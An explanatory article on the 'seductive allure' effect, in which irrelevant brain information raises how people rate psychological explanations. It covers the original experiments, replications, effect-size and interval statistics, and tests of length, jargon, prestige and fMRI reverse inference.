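# The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations and its replication record

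## What the effect is and how experiments measure it

The seductive allure effect is people's tendency to rate an explanation of human behaviour higher when it contains a statement about the brain, even when that statement adds nothing to the explanation's logic. Psychologists call such a statement superfluous neuroscience information. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) named the effect in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*. They found that non-experts preferred explanations with an irrelevant sentence about the brain, and that the sentence raised the ratings of bad explanations most.

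The effect attracts interest partly because brain research can influence public decisions. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, mention that irrelevant brain evidence could sway a jury and that schools may adopt policies based on unsupported claims about children's brains. The experiments only ask people to read a paragraph and give it a numerical rating.

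### One item in four versions

The 2008 experiments used 18 short texts, called items. Each item describes a psychological finding and then explains it. One describes a study of the "curse of knowledge", in which researchers listed facts that about half of all people knew. Participants marked the facts they knew and then estimated what percentage of other people would know each one. They guessed too high for the facts they knew. For example, someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people knew it, when the correct answer was 50%.

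Each participant reads one of four possible answers to the question "Why does this happen?" *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) prints all four in slightly edited wording. They are paraphrased below.

| | Good explanation | Circular explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | People find it hard to take another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | People make more mistakes when they judge what others know. They judge their own knowledge much better. |
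| With neuroscience | Brain scans point to frontal-lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. People find it hard to take another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | Brain scans point to frontal-lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes when they judge what others know. They judge their own knowledge much better. |

The good explanation contains a mechanism that accounts for the direction of the error. Someone who cannot set her own knowledge aside will guess too high for exactly the facts she knows. The circular explanation restates the finding as its own cause by saying that people misjudge what others know because they make mistakes in judging what others know. It does not explain why the guesses are too high rather than too low. The experimenters took the good explanations from the original researchers or psychology textbooks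 and wrote the circular ones to contain no mechanism.

The brain sentence is the same in both columns. It attributes the curse to "the frontal lobe brain circuitry, known to be involved in self-knowledge". From this a reader learns where in the head something happens, and that the area has a known connection with self-knowledge, which the task description already implied. She doesn't learn why knowing a fact raises her estimate of how many other people know it. The frontal lobe could be replaced with the parietal lobe without changing anything else in the explanation. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, describes the mistake as confusing localisation with explanation.

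In other items, the added material is irrelevant because it repeats what the explanation already says. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes this material as mostly a translation. For example, "how people process faces" becomes a phrase about how the fusiform face area, a patch of the brain that responds to faces, reacts to them.

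Neuroscience could explain the curse of knowledge if it traced how activity in some circuit leads people to overestimate how many others know a fact when they know it themselves, but not when they don't. The objection to the frontal-lobe sentence is only that it falls far short of this. Some critics have suggested that the additions may still improve the explanations a little, in which case rating them higher would not be an error. The experimenters reply that expert neuroscientists read the material and agreed that it did not explain why the phenomena happened. This is a reasonable check, but it depends on the experts' idea of what an explanation should do, which lay readers may not share.

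### Ratings and the 2 × 2 design

The standard measure is a rating of satisfaction. Participants see the description and one explanation, then rate the explanation in whole numbers from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying), with 0 as neutral. Väth and colleagues used a scale from −2 to +2 in their classroom experiment, and in their online experiment they asked about the explanation's quality instead of satisfaction. In one study, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins had participants choose between two explanations. They concede that this is less like ordinary life, where people rarely see two explanations of one finding side by side.

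Averaging the ratings treats the steps on the scale as equal, but nobody knows whether the step from 0 to 1 is as large, in felt satisfaction, as the step from 2 to 3. Many analyses average the ratings anyway. Väth and colleagues fitted a statistical model that uses only the order of the answers, and present their averages as an illustration.

Two factors with two levels each (good or circular explanations, with or without neuroscience) make four conditions, so this is called a 2 × 2 design. It lets one experiment answer three questions. Suppose the average ratings were as follows (the numbers are invented).

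| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| Circular explanation | −1.0 | 0.0 |

The main effect of quality is the average difference between the rows. Good explanations score 2.0 points higher than circular ones without neuroscience and 1.2 points higher with it, so the main effect is 1.6 points. The main effect of neuroscience is the average difference between the columns. Adding neuroscience raises the score by 0.2 points for good explanations and 1.0 for circular ones, so the main effect is 0.6 points. The interaction is the difference between those two increases, 0.8 points.

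A main effect of neuroscience with no interaction would mean that the brain sentence raises ratings of good and circular explanations equally, so readers would still see the gap between them. With the interaction in the table, the gap narrows from 2.0 points to 1.2. This result is more worrying because the irrelevant sentence partly hides a fault that readers would otherwise notice. Researchers can also add factors such as the reader's expertise, in which case a three-way interaction would mean that the narrowing differs between novices and experts.

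The basic design cannot separate the effect of neuroscience from the effects of other changes that come with an extra sentence, such as greater length. Testing these other possible causes requires additional conditions.

### Who sees which version, and what counts as a replication

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version of the material. In the classroom experiment, for example, each student drew a paper slip with one of the four explanations on it and rated that one. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees all versions. The online experiment by Väth and colleagues used this design, and each person read about four different phenomena, one in each of the four conditions.

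People use rating scales differently, so one person's +1 may be another's +2. A within-subjects design removes this noise by comparing each person's ratings with one another, so it needs fewer participants. But participants can also notice that only some explanations mention the brain, and may guess what the experimenters are after. In a between-subjects design they have nothing to compare, which is closer to reading a single news story, but the design needs a larger sample. Many experiments mix the two. In two of the three 2008 experiments, every participant saw both good and circular explanations, but either all of them contained neuroscience or none did. In the third, which had only 22 students, every participant saw good and circular explanations both with and without neuroscience.

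A direct (or exact) replication repeats an experiment with the same materials and method, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis by a different approach. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins give an example of each. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues reused the 2008 texts, whereas Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah gave participants a mock news article about psychological research, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. A failed direct replication casts doubt on the original result. When a conceptual replication fails, it is often hard to tell whether the fault lies with the original claim or the new materials, but a successful one is better evidence than a direct replication that the effect does not depend on 18 particular paragraphs.

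The boundary between the kinds of replication is loose. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor list the 2015 experiments as direct replications, although the first experiment used four of the 18 items and added versions of different lengths. Those four items were chosen because pilot participants had consistently rated the circular version below the good one.

### Effect sizes and intervals

A raw effect size is a difference in the units of the rating scale, such as "the brain sentence raised the average rating by half a point". This is easy to understand, but it is hard to judge whether the difference is large. Neuroskeptic complained that nobody can say whether one point on a seven-point scale of satisfaction is "a lot" or "a little".

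A standardised effect size is the raw difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings scatter around their average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.75 points, a raw difference of 0.5 becomes 0.5 / 1.75, or about 0.29. This quantity is Cohen's d. Because the units cancel out, researchers can compare experiments that used different scales; the statistical primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the case of seven-point and nine-point ratings. In small samples d comes out slightly too large on average. Hedges' g corrects for this, and *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* gives the formula, in which N is the total number of participants in the two groups:

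g = d × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

With 20 people in each group, the correction lowers d by about 2%, so d = 0.29 becomes g = 0.28. If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a g of 0.28 means that about 61% of people who read the brain sentence give a rating above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Standardised effect sizes are not always comparable across studies. The same half-point difference in ratings gives a larger g when ratings within a group vary less. Some studies also divide by the standard deviation of participants' differences between two conditions, which gives a different quantity from the between-subjects d.

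To estimate the overall effect, researchers combine many experiments in a meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of their effect sizes. The confidence interval describes how precisely that average is known. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* points out that people sometimes mistake it for a measure of how much the effect varies from study to study. The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study is expected to fall. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* gives the usual convention that such intervals should contain the new study's true effect 95% of the time.

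An invented example shows how much the confidence interval and the prediction interval can differ. Suppose the average effect is g = 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05, and the true effects of individual studies have a standard deviation of 0.25. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.30 plus or minus twice the standard error, or 0.20 to 0.40. The prediction interval also includes the variation between studies, so it uses √(0.05² + 0.25²), about 0.255, in place of the standard error and runs from roughly −0.21 to 0.81. The average is clearly above zero, but the true effect in the next study could be zero or negative. Adding more studies would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width but would not shrink the prediction interval much, because the true effects differ between studies.

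### What a brain scan records

The frontal-lobe sentence begins by citing brain scans. Such scans usually come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygenation, not thoughts or the firing of neurons. Active neurons use more oxygen, but blood flow to the area rises by a larger proportion than oxygen use, typically two to four times as much in the sensory areas where researchers first measured it. The nearby blood therefore ends up richer in oxygen, with less deoxygenated haemoglobin, and the scanner registers a stronger signal. A coloured patch on a brain image usually marks a place where this signal differed between a task and a comparison condition.

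Even inferring neural activity from the signal is less reliable than it looks. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people and estimated their brains' oxygen use separately from the signal. In about 40% of the voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. These estimates also depend on a model, however, and oxygen use did rise overall across the areas where the signal rose during mental arithmetic. Falling signals were much harder to interpret.

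Reverse inference means concluding that a mental process occurred because a brain region linked with it was active. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, for example, but the primer *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* notes that learning, surprise and attention do too. An active amygdala therefore does not show that someone is afraid. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) sets out the form of the argument: area Z was active in this task; in other studies, area Z was active when process X was at work; therefore process X was at work here. This conclusion does not follow unless area Z is active only when process X is at work.

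Reverse inference can still be evidence, and Poldrack calculated how strong it was in one case. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a region of Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe traditionally associated with language. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%), so activity there is about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it. By the usual convention, a ratio of this kind (a Bayes factor) between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. Seeing the region active should raise someone's estimate of the probability that a task involved language from 0.5 to 0.69, or from 0.2 to only about 0.36. Some researchers have concluded from Poldrack's argument that all reverse inferences are invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, an fMRI study that relies on a reverse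 inference, rejects that conclusion as too pessimistic. Poldrack himself regards reverse inference as an imperfect tool that is stronger when the region responds selectively and when behavioural evidence points the same way.

The size of the region also matters. When Poldrack shrank his region to a cube 4 mm wide, the ratio rose to 4.5, and when he enlarged it to 40 mm, the ratio fell to 1.7. The frontal lobe is far larger than that, so a reader who takes activity in "frontal lobe brain circuitry" as a sign that self-knowledge produces the curse of knowledge is making a reverse inference from very weak evidence.

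## Adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain

Deena Skolnick Weisberg began measuring how much credit readers give to irrelevant sentences about the brain while she was a doctoral student at Yale. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *If it sounds like neuroscience, it must be true*, she kept seeing news stories about the brain's signature for love, greed or aggression, and often found their explanations unconvincing. She wondered whether information about the brain could be so persuasive that it made the public worse at evaluating research.

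Weisberg and colleagues tested this in 2008 with three groups who knew different amounts of neuroscience: 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course, and 48 people with advanced training in the field. All three groups rated explanations of the same 18 phenomena.

### Novices, students and experts

Each novice read only explanations with a brain sentence or only explanations without one, so the two columns of ratings below come from different people.

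| Novices' average rating | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanations | 0.86 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Circular explanations | −0.73 | 0.16 | +0.89 |

Without neuroscience, novices rated good explanations 1.59 points above circular ones. Adding the brain sentence barely changed the ratings of good explanations, but it raised circular ones from clearly unsatisfying to slightly better than neutral. This reduced the gap to 0.74 points, a little under half its original size. The top of the scale probably didn't limit the gain for good explanations, because their average was more than two points below the maximum.

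Novices who read the brain sentence were worse at distinguishing good explanations from circular ones, but they still preferred the good ones, rating them 0.90 on average versus 0.16 for the circular ones. People sometimes overstate this result. For example, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) write in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that non-experts found good and circular explanations equally satisfying when neuroscience was present.

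The 22 students took the test before and after their course. The brain sentence raised their ratings of circular explanations, as it had for novices, and the course did not change this. One possible reason is that a neuroscience course mostly teaches facts about the brain, while noticing that an explanation is circular takes a different skill.

By contrast, the brain sentence did not raise the experts' ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones by 0.63 points, from 0.41 (mildly satisfying) to −0.22 (mildly unsatisfying). These ratings do not fit Yale Alumni Magazine's description of true experts as "immune" to the effect, because an immune reader would have given the same rating with or without the sentence.

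This penalty may be reasonable. In the good explanation of the curse of knowledge, the brain sentence presents frontal-lobe circuitry as the cause and mentions people's trouble with other points of view only separately. A trained reader could fairly conclude that the explanation now gives the wrong cause. If that is what the experts thought, the added sentence made the explanation worse, and novices should have lowered their ratings of good explanations too.

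All three groups rated good explanations above circular ones overall. The experiments therefore don't support the idea that a mention of the brain leaves lay readers unable to judge an explanation.

### How much the small groups can show

The novice experiment is the strongest of the three because the experimenters randomly assigned people to read explanations with or without neuroscience, and the sample was reasonably large. The other two groups were small, so their results could easily be far off.

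If the experts split evenly into two groups of 24 and their average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point, as in later experiments with other readers, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.63-point drop would run from about 0.05 to 1.2. The experts probably did mark good explanations down for the added neuroscience, but the true drop could be tiny or about twice the estimate.

The same problem affects the finding that the course changed nothing. If the change in the sentence's effect varied between students with a standard deviation of 1 point, an average change of less than about 0.44 points, half the novices' gain, would not be statistically significant in a group of 22. If the course had weakened the effect by a quarter, the study would most likely have missed it.

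Neuroskeptic, who called the paper excellent but thought its data supported only modest conclusions, pointed out in January 2009 that the experts had an average age of 27, compared with 20 in the other two groups. The experts may also have differed in education, intelligence and beliefs, so something other than their neuroscience training may have protected them. Neuroskeptic also could not tell whether the novices were students, internet users or friends of the experimenters, and ten of the novices gave no age. Yale Alumni Magazine reported that the novices had no training in psychology or neuroscience, but this doesn't show how the experimenters recruited them.

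Only the student experiment followed the same people through some training, and it found no benefit from it. The evidence that expertise protects readers comes from comparing different people, who may have differed before any of them studied the brain.

### What else changed along with the sentence

Other criticisms concern the texts, because the 2008 versions with a brain sentence differed from the versions without one in more than the neuroscience.

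Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins concede that the 2008 explanations with neuroscience were always longer than those without, and earlier research had found that people prefer longer explanations even when the extra words add nothing. The blogger Neuroskeptic added that the longer versions were also more complex, since they contained both a psychological explanation and a neuroscientific one, and suggested a third condition, "double psychology", with extra psychological material or terminology in place of the brain sentence. Without that condition, the data show only that people prefer longer explanations with more jargon. Later experiments controlled for length and jargon and still found that neuroscience raised ratings.

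The 2008 paper largely accepted this point. Its discussion, which Neuroskeptic quotes, says that the results are "not necessarily limited to neuroscience or even to psychology" and that readers may have responded to a more general property of the added text. Neuroskeptic replied that this is a large caveat for a paper about the allure of neuroscience.

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, found a subtler fault. The added material interrupted the text and also changed the grammar of the explanation. Without neuroscience, the circular version says that the curse of knowledge happens because people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The restatement comes straight after "because", where a reader expects a cause, so the circularity is easy to see. With neuroscience,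 "because" introduces the frontal-lobe circuitry, and the restatement follows in its own sentence. There it looks like an additional observation instead of the cause, so a reader has less reason to object to it.

If this criticism is right, any added sentence might have helped hide the circularity, even one unrelated to the brain. The criticism would also explain why the added material helped circular explanations but did nothing for good ones, which have no circularity to hide.

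Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested this by rewriting the 18 texts so that each explanation stayed intact, including its "because," and the brain information came in a separate sentence at the end. For the curse of knowledge, they added that self-knowledge engages a neural circuit in the frontal lobes. Ninety-one undergraduates at Villanova University each rated how good the explanations of all 18 phenomena were, on a scale from −3 to +3. Some explanations were good and others were circular, and they appeared with or without the added neuroscience.

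The brain sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points, almost exactly as much as neuroscience had raised novices' ratings of circular explanations in 2008. The grammatical fault therefore cannot fully explain the effect. But this time the good explanations benefited too. The students rated good explanations 0.70 points above circular ones on average, and the experimenters found no interaction between neuroscience and the quality of the explanation.

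In the original 2008 experiment, the brain sentence concealed a fault, whereas in the rewritten version it made every explanation look better and left readers about as able as before to see which was good. The 2008 interaction may therefore be partly due to the way the original sentences hid the circularity. We can't tell from this comparison, because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the wording of the question. Väth and colleagues later made a similar change, putting the neuroscience in its own sentence so that the wording of the underlying explanation stayed the same.

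Some of the brain sentences may also have contained a little real information. One of the 18 phenomena is the attentional blink, in which people often miss a second target that appears very soon after a first one. In their first experiment, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues told readers that earlier research had linked the active frontal areas with attention. Someone who had not thought of the phenomenon as a failure of attention could learn something from this. For their second experiment, they shortened the sentence to say only that areas in the frontal lobe were active. They made similar small edits elsewhere to ensure that no sentence had any explanatory power, and removed some jargon.

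In the second experiment, with 90 students, the neuroscience raised ratings by 0.48 points compared with no added information, down from 0.88. That drop is larger than chance alone would usually produce. It may mean that almost half of the original gain was a sensible response to real information, but the experimenters also broke the texts into bullet points, which may have made the explanations easier to judge. The neuroscience still raised ratings after they had tried to remove everything useful from the sentences.

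### Five replications with circular explanations

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tested the effect on more people. Their paper is mainly about pictures of the brain, which had little or no effect on readers in their ten experiments. One possible reason was that the public had grown more sceptical of neuroscience since 2008. If so, irrelevant sentences about the brain should have lost their effect too, so the researchers replicated the 2008 text experiment five times.

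They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some read circular explanations with neuroscience and others read them without it. The ratings ran from 1 to 7, so the averages below have 4 subtracted to match the scale from −3 to +3.

| Replication | Participants | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience | Gain | 95% confidence interval for the gain |
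|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.18 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 148 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| 3 | 157 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.02 to 0.63 |
| 4 | 152 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.14 to 0.76 |
| 5 | 219 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.68 |

The brain sentence raised the average rating in all five replications. In the first, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero, but its confidence interval overlaps with all the others, so it doesn't conflict with them. Michael and colleagues combined the five results with the original one in a meta-analysis and estimated a gain of 0.40 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). They concluded that people had not become savvy enough about neuroscience to resist its influence.

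A gain of 0.40 is about 7% of the scale's range. Individual ratings in these experiments had a standard deviation of about 1 point, so roughly two thirds of the people who read the brain sentence would give a rating above the average of those who did not. This shift is modest and would be hard to notice in any single reader.

These replications test only part of the 2008 result. They show that irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation more satisfying. Michael and colleagues report no ratings of good explanations, so their data can't show whether it also makes bad explanations harder to tell from good ones.

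### Why the first estimate was larger

In the original 2008 experiment, novices' ratings of circular explanations rose by 0.89 points, more than twice the pooled estimate, which includes that experiment. The five replications alone, weighted by number of participants, average a gain of about 0.34. The original gain is above all five of their confidence intervals.

The first estimate of an effect tends to be too high because researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than weak ones. The editorial *Registered Reports* says that scientific culture gives researchers few incentives to run replications or report negative results. A small experiment has to find a large difference to reach statistical significance, so if only significant results reach readers, they will mostly see experiments in which chance pushed the estimate upwards. A replication that is reported whatever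 it finds avoids this bias, so its estimate is usually lower.

Suppose the true gain for circular explanations in the 2008 experiment was 0.34 points. With about 40 novices in each group and a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, so a gain must exceed about 0.44 to be significant. Only about a third of such experiments would find a significant gain. The average gain in those experiments would be about 0.59, roughly 70% too high, even if every researcher worked honestly.

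Selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, however. Under the same assumptions, fewer than one experiment in a hundred would find a gain of 0.89 or more. The 2008 novices probably did respond more strongly than the people in the later replications.

The ratings without neuroscience suggest one reason. The 2008 novices gave circular explanations without neuroscience an average of −0.73, so they could see that something was wrong. The online participants gave the same kind of explanation about +0.16, which is also what the 2008 novices gave circular explanations with the brain sentence. The online participants already didn't object much to circular explanations, so the brain sentence had less objection to offset.

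It is unclear why they were so lenient. In an experiment by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, Mechanical Turk workers gave higher ratings overall than undergraduates (0.37 compared with 0.10). The 2008 novices also read good explanations, which gave them a standard to judge by, whereas participants who read only circular explanations may take them to be the normal quality. Circularity may also be hard to see in some of the 18 items even without a brain sentence, which may be why Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins used a pilot test to pick their four.

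The gain also depends on the phenomenon. Across good and circular explanations of those four items, adding neuroscience raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34. For one of the four, it lowered the rating slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. An average over 18 phenomena can therefore combine large effects for some with no effect for others.

The first estimate did not shrink in every later experiment. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found a gain of 0.88 points when they first reused the 18 texts. Each student in that experiment could compare explanations with and without neuroscience. The 2008 novices and the online participants could not, so something else must explain the difference between their gains. Across these experiments, the gain from a brain sentence ranged from 0.16 to 0.89 points, and much of that variation seems to depend on who the readers were and what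 else they had read.

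## Why the added sentence raises ratings

A sentence about the brain could raise ratings because it makes an explanation longer, usually adds technical terms, may distract readers from a circular argument, and gives the explanation the prestige of an admired science. Two other possible reasons are specific to the brain. People may assume that any explanation of the mind must ultimately refer to the brain. Or they may find it odd, without putting it into words, that an immaterial mind can move a physical body, and so prefer explanations that leave the mind out.

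Researchers can separate these causes by replacing the brain sentence with something that shares one of its properties and seeing how much of the gain in ratings remains. Most of these tests come from two 2015 papers. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins ran three experiments with undergraduates and Mechanical Turk workers. The group sizes in the paper add up to 811 people, but the samples in the abstract add up to 736. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues ran four experiments with 385 students, using their rewritten texts with the brain information in a separate final sentence. Each student read all 18 items, three in each of six conditions, which combined good or circular explanations with three kinds of added material. The kinds of material changed from one experiment to the next.

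In the neuroscience version of the item on confirmation bias, for example, students read that the task activates the amygdala, which is involved in processing emotion. In the social-science version, they read that the number of people in the room affects the size of the effect. In the "hard science" version, they read that the expression of a gene for a stress-hormone receptor affects people's response to emotional messages. None of these statements explains why people favour evidence for what they already believe.

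The table shows how far apart the average ratings were, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Neuroscience vs nothing added | Neuroscience vs social science | Neuroscience vs hard science | Hard science vs social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (91 students) | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| 2 (90 students) | 0.48 | 0.31 | – | – |
| 3 (96 students) | – | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 (108 students) | – | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.07 |

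Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the last one, −0.07.

### Length

A preference for longer explanations doesn't fully explain the higher ratings in Experiment 2. Adding a social-science sentence raised ratings by 0.18 points compared with no added sentence, but adding a brain sentence of similar length raised them by 0.31 points more than that.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concluded that length could not account for the effect. It could not account for all of it, but it may have contributed, since the 95% confidence interval for the 0.18-point difference runs from about −0.05 to 0.41.

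Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins saw a different problem with this test. Readers may mark down an explanation of mental rotation because a sentence about industrialised societies seems out of place in it, which would exaggerate the advantage of neuroscience. The researchers therefore varied length without adding another science. They padded the versions without neuroscience with psychological wording that added nothing, and trimmed the versions with neuroscience to the length of the original psychological ones.

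Each of 204 undergraduates and 177 Mechanical Turk workers rated one of these explanations for each of four phenomena. Each person's four explanations were either all long or all short, and either all or none of them contained neuroscience.

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Short explanations | 0.12 |
| Long explanations | 0.34 |
| Without neuroscience | 0.11 |
| With neuroscience | 0.34 |

Length and neuroscience each independently added a little over 0.2 points, so neuroscience raises ratings even when the word count stays the same. The experiment also shows how much the unequal lengths in the 2008 texts could matter. Here, comparing short explanations without neuroscience to long ones with it would give a gain of roughly 0.45 points, about half of it from the extra words. This is close to the 0.40 points that Michael and colleagues estimated, although their participants read only circular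 explanations.

The padded explanations are also roughly the "double psychology" condition that Neuroskeptic asked for in 2009. Extra psychology raised ratings, as he suspected it might, but extra neuroscience raised them more.

The length effect may be less dependable than it appears from the average. Women rated long explanations 0.41 points above short ones, while men rated both about the same (0.27 for long and 0.33 for short). The experimenters had not expected this difference and could not explain it.

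### Jargon

Technical vocabulary can make weak material look better. An earlier experiment by Eriksson, which both 2015 papers cite, found that people rated a scientific abstract higher in quality when it included a meaningless equation. Perhaps "frontal lobe brain circuitry" raises ratings in the same way, and any other impressive phrase would too.

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested whether technical jargon raises ratings by writing two versions of each brain explanation for 88 undergraduates and 82 Mechanical Turk workers. One version used plain phrases such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and the other used as many technical terms as possible, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Both versions received an average rating of about 0.29. The comparison group, 90 people from their length experiment who had read short explanations without neuroscience, gave an average rating of −0.03.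 Mentioning the brain in plain language was apparently enough to raise ratings.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, it is imprecise. With about 85 people in each group and four widely scattered ratings from each person, the true difference between the plain and technical versions could easily be 0.3 points in either direction, about as large as the whole gain from neuroscience. The experiment makes a large jargon effect unlikely but cannot exclude a moderate one. Second, the comparison group came from a different experiment. Those 90 people did not have to justify their ratings or pass an attention check, whereas the jargon experiment excluded 50 people for failing one.

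The hard-science sentences are better evidence against jargon as the cause of the higher ratings. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues filled them with terms such as "epigenetic changes", "glucocorticoid receptor" and "APOE4 gene", and one included an equation. The brain sentences contained less jargon, but students still rated explanations with them about a third of a point higher in both experiments that made the comparison.

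### Hiding the circularity

If the brain sentence works mainly by hiding circularity, it should help circular explanations much more than good ones. It did so for the novices in the 2008 study, but mostly not for later readers. In all four experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, the kind of added sentence did not interact with the quality of the explanation. In the length experiment by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, the best-fitting statistical model also had terms for quality and neuroscience but no interaction between them.

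Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins nevertheless concluded that neuroscience is good at disguising bad explanations. They based this on an experiment in which they showed 130 undergraduates and 130 Mechanical Turk workers a good explanation and a circular one side by side, and asked which was more satisfying. Participants could also answer that the two were equal, so someone who picked at random would choose the good explanation a third of the time.

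| Which explanations contained neuroscience | Share of trials on which people chose the good one |
|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

People were worst at choosing the good explanation when only its circular rival mentioned the brain. This was mainly due to the undergraduates. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, the difference between this condition and the one without neuroscience was too small to distinguish from chance.

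The drop to 51.7% matters in practice because it means a brain sentence can help a bad explanation compete with a good one. But it is weak evidence that the sentence hides the bad explanation's circularity. If a brain sentence raised the appeal of any explanation by the same small amount, readers who saw the circularity as clearly as ever would still choose the circular explanation more often when it alone had the sentence. If the sentence hid the flaw, people should also have had more trouble when both explanations contained neuroscience than when neither did. Instead, they did somewhat better, choosing the good explanation 72.0% of the time.

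Participants' written reasons also suggest that the added sentence raises ratings by seeming like a merit, more than by hiding the explanation's flaws. Of the reasons that mentioned the brain, 84% treated it as a point in the explanation's favour. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others recognised that the neuroscience was irrelevant. One undergraduate wanted to know why the phenomenon occurs, not "what the brain is doing".

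If careless reading caused the effect, careful thinkers should resist it. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues measured careful thinking in two ways. The students took the Cognitive Reflection Task, which has three questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The students also judged whether the conclusions of 16 short arguments followed from their premises. Some conclusions, such as that cigarettes are good for health, contradicted common knowledge, and others used made-up words.

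In Experiments 2 to 4, students who did well on at least one of these tests were better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but the brain sentence raised their ratings about as much as everyone else's. Only one of the 18 correlations between careful thinking and the size of this increase was significant, and it was weak. The results can't rule out that careful thinking protects readers slightly, because each student's increase comes from only 12 ratings and is therefore noisy. But they suggest that readers can notice a circular argument and still rate the explanation higher because it mentions the brain.

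### The prestige of science

Neuroscience might raise ratings because people respect it. If so, other respected sciences should raise them too. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins make the related suggestion that many people doubt whether psychology is a real science, so they welcome anything that makes a psychological explanation sound more scientific.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues first checked whether their students respected neuroscience. The students rated nine disciplines on scientific rigour, on how much more experts know than ordinary people, and on prestige in society. Neuroscience ranked highest, slightly ahead of biology, chemistry and genetics. Psychology was in the middle, and sociology, cultural anthropology and political science were at the bottom. The students also decided whether traits such as "intelligent" and "warm" better described behavioural neuroscientists or cultural psychologists.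 In Experiment 2, they assigned about 70% of the competence traits to the neuroscientists and 83% of the warmth traits to the cultural psychologists.

So the students admired the natural sciences far more than the social sciences, which should have made the hard-science sentences much more effective than the social-science ones. The hard-science sentences did better by 0.20 points in Experiment 3, but worse by 0.07 in Experiment 4, which was run online at a large public university on the other side of the United States. Weighted by the number of students, their average advantage is about 0.06 points. In the same two experiments, the brain sentences did better than the hard-science ones by 0.33 and 0.36 points.

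The hard-science sentences might have failed because they were badly written. To check this, the experimenters showed 39 other students the added sentences without the explanations and asked whether each was the kind that might appear in an academic publication or textbook. On a scale from 1 to 7, the hard-science sentences scored 5.03, the neuroscience sentences 4.57 and the social-science sentences 4.36. The groups of judges were small (12 to 14 students), but there was no sign in the ratings that the hard-science sentences were worse.

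The neuroscience version scored higher than the hard-science version for 16 of the 18 good explanations and 12 of the 18 circular ones, so the result did not depend on a few odd items. It also scored higher on average whether the hard-science sentence came from genetics, from biology and biochemistry, or from mathematics, physics and computer science.

Prestige could still contribute, since neuroscience was both the most admired discipline and the one that raised ratings most when added. But it was only slightly more admired than the other natural sciences. The much larger gap in admiration between the natural and social sciences raised ratings by almost nothing, so it would be strange if neuroscience's small lead raised them by a third of a point.

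### The brain as the right kind of cause

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues prefer what they call the "brain-as-engine-of-mind" hypothesis. On this view, people believe that the brain is the best explanation for the mind, so any mention of it seems informative. A fact about genes or quantum mechanics may come from an equally impressive science, but readers don't see what it has to do with the phenomenon being explained.

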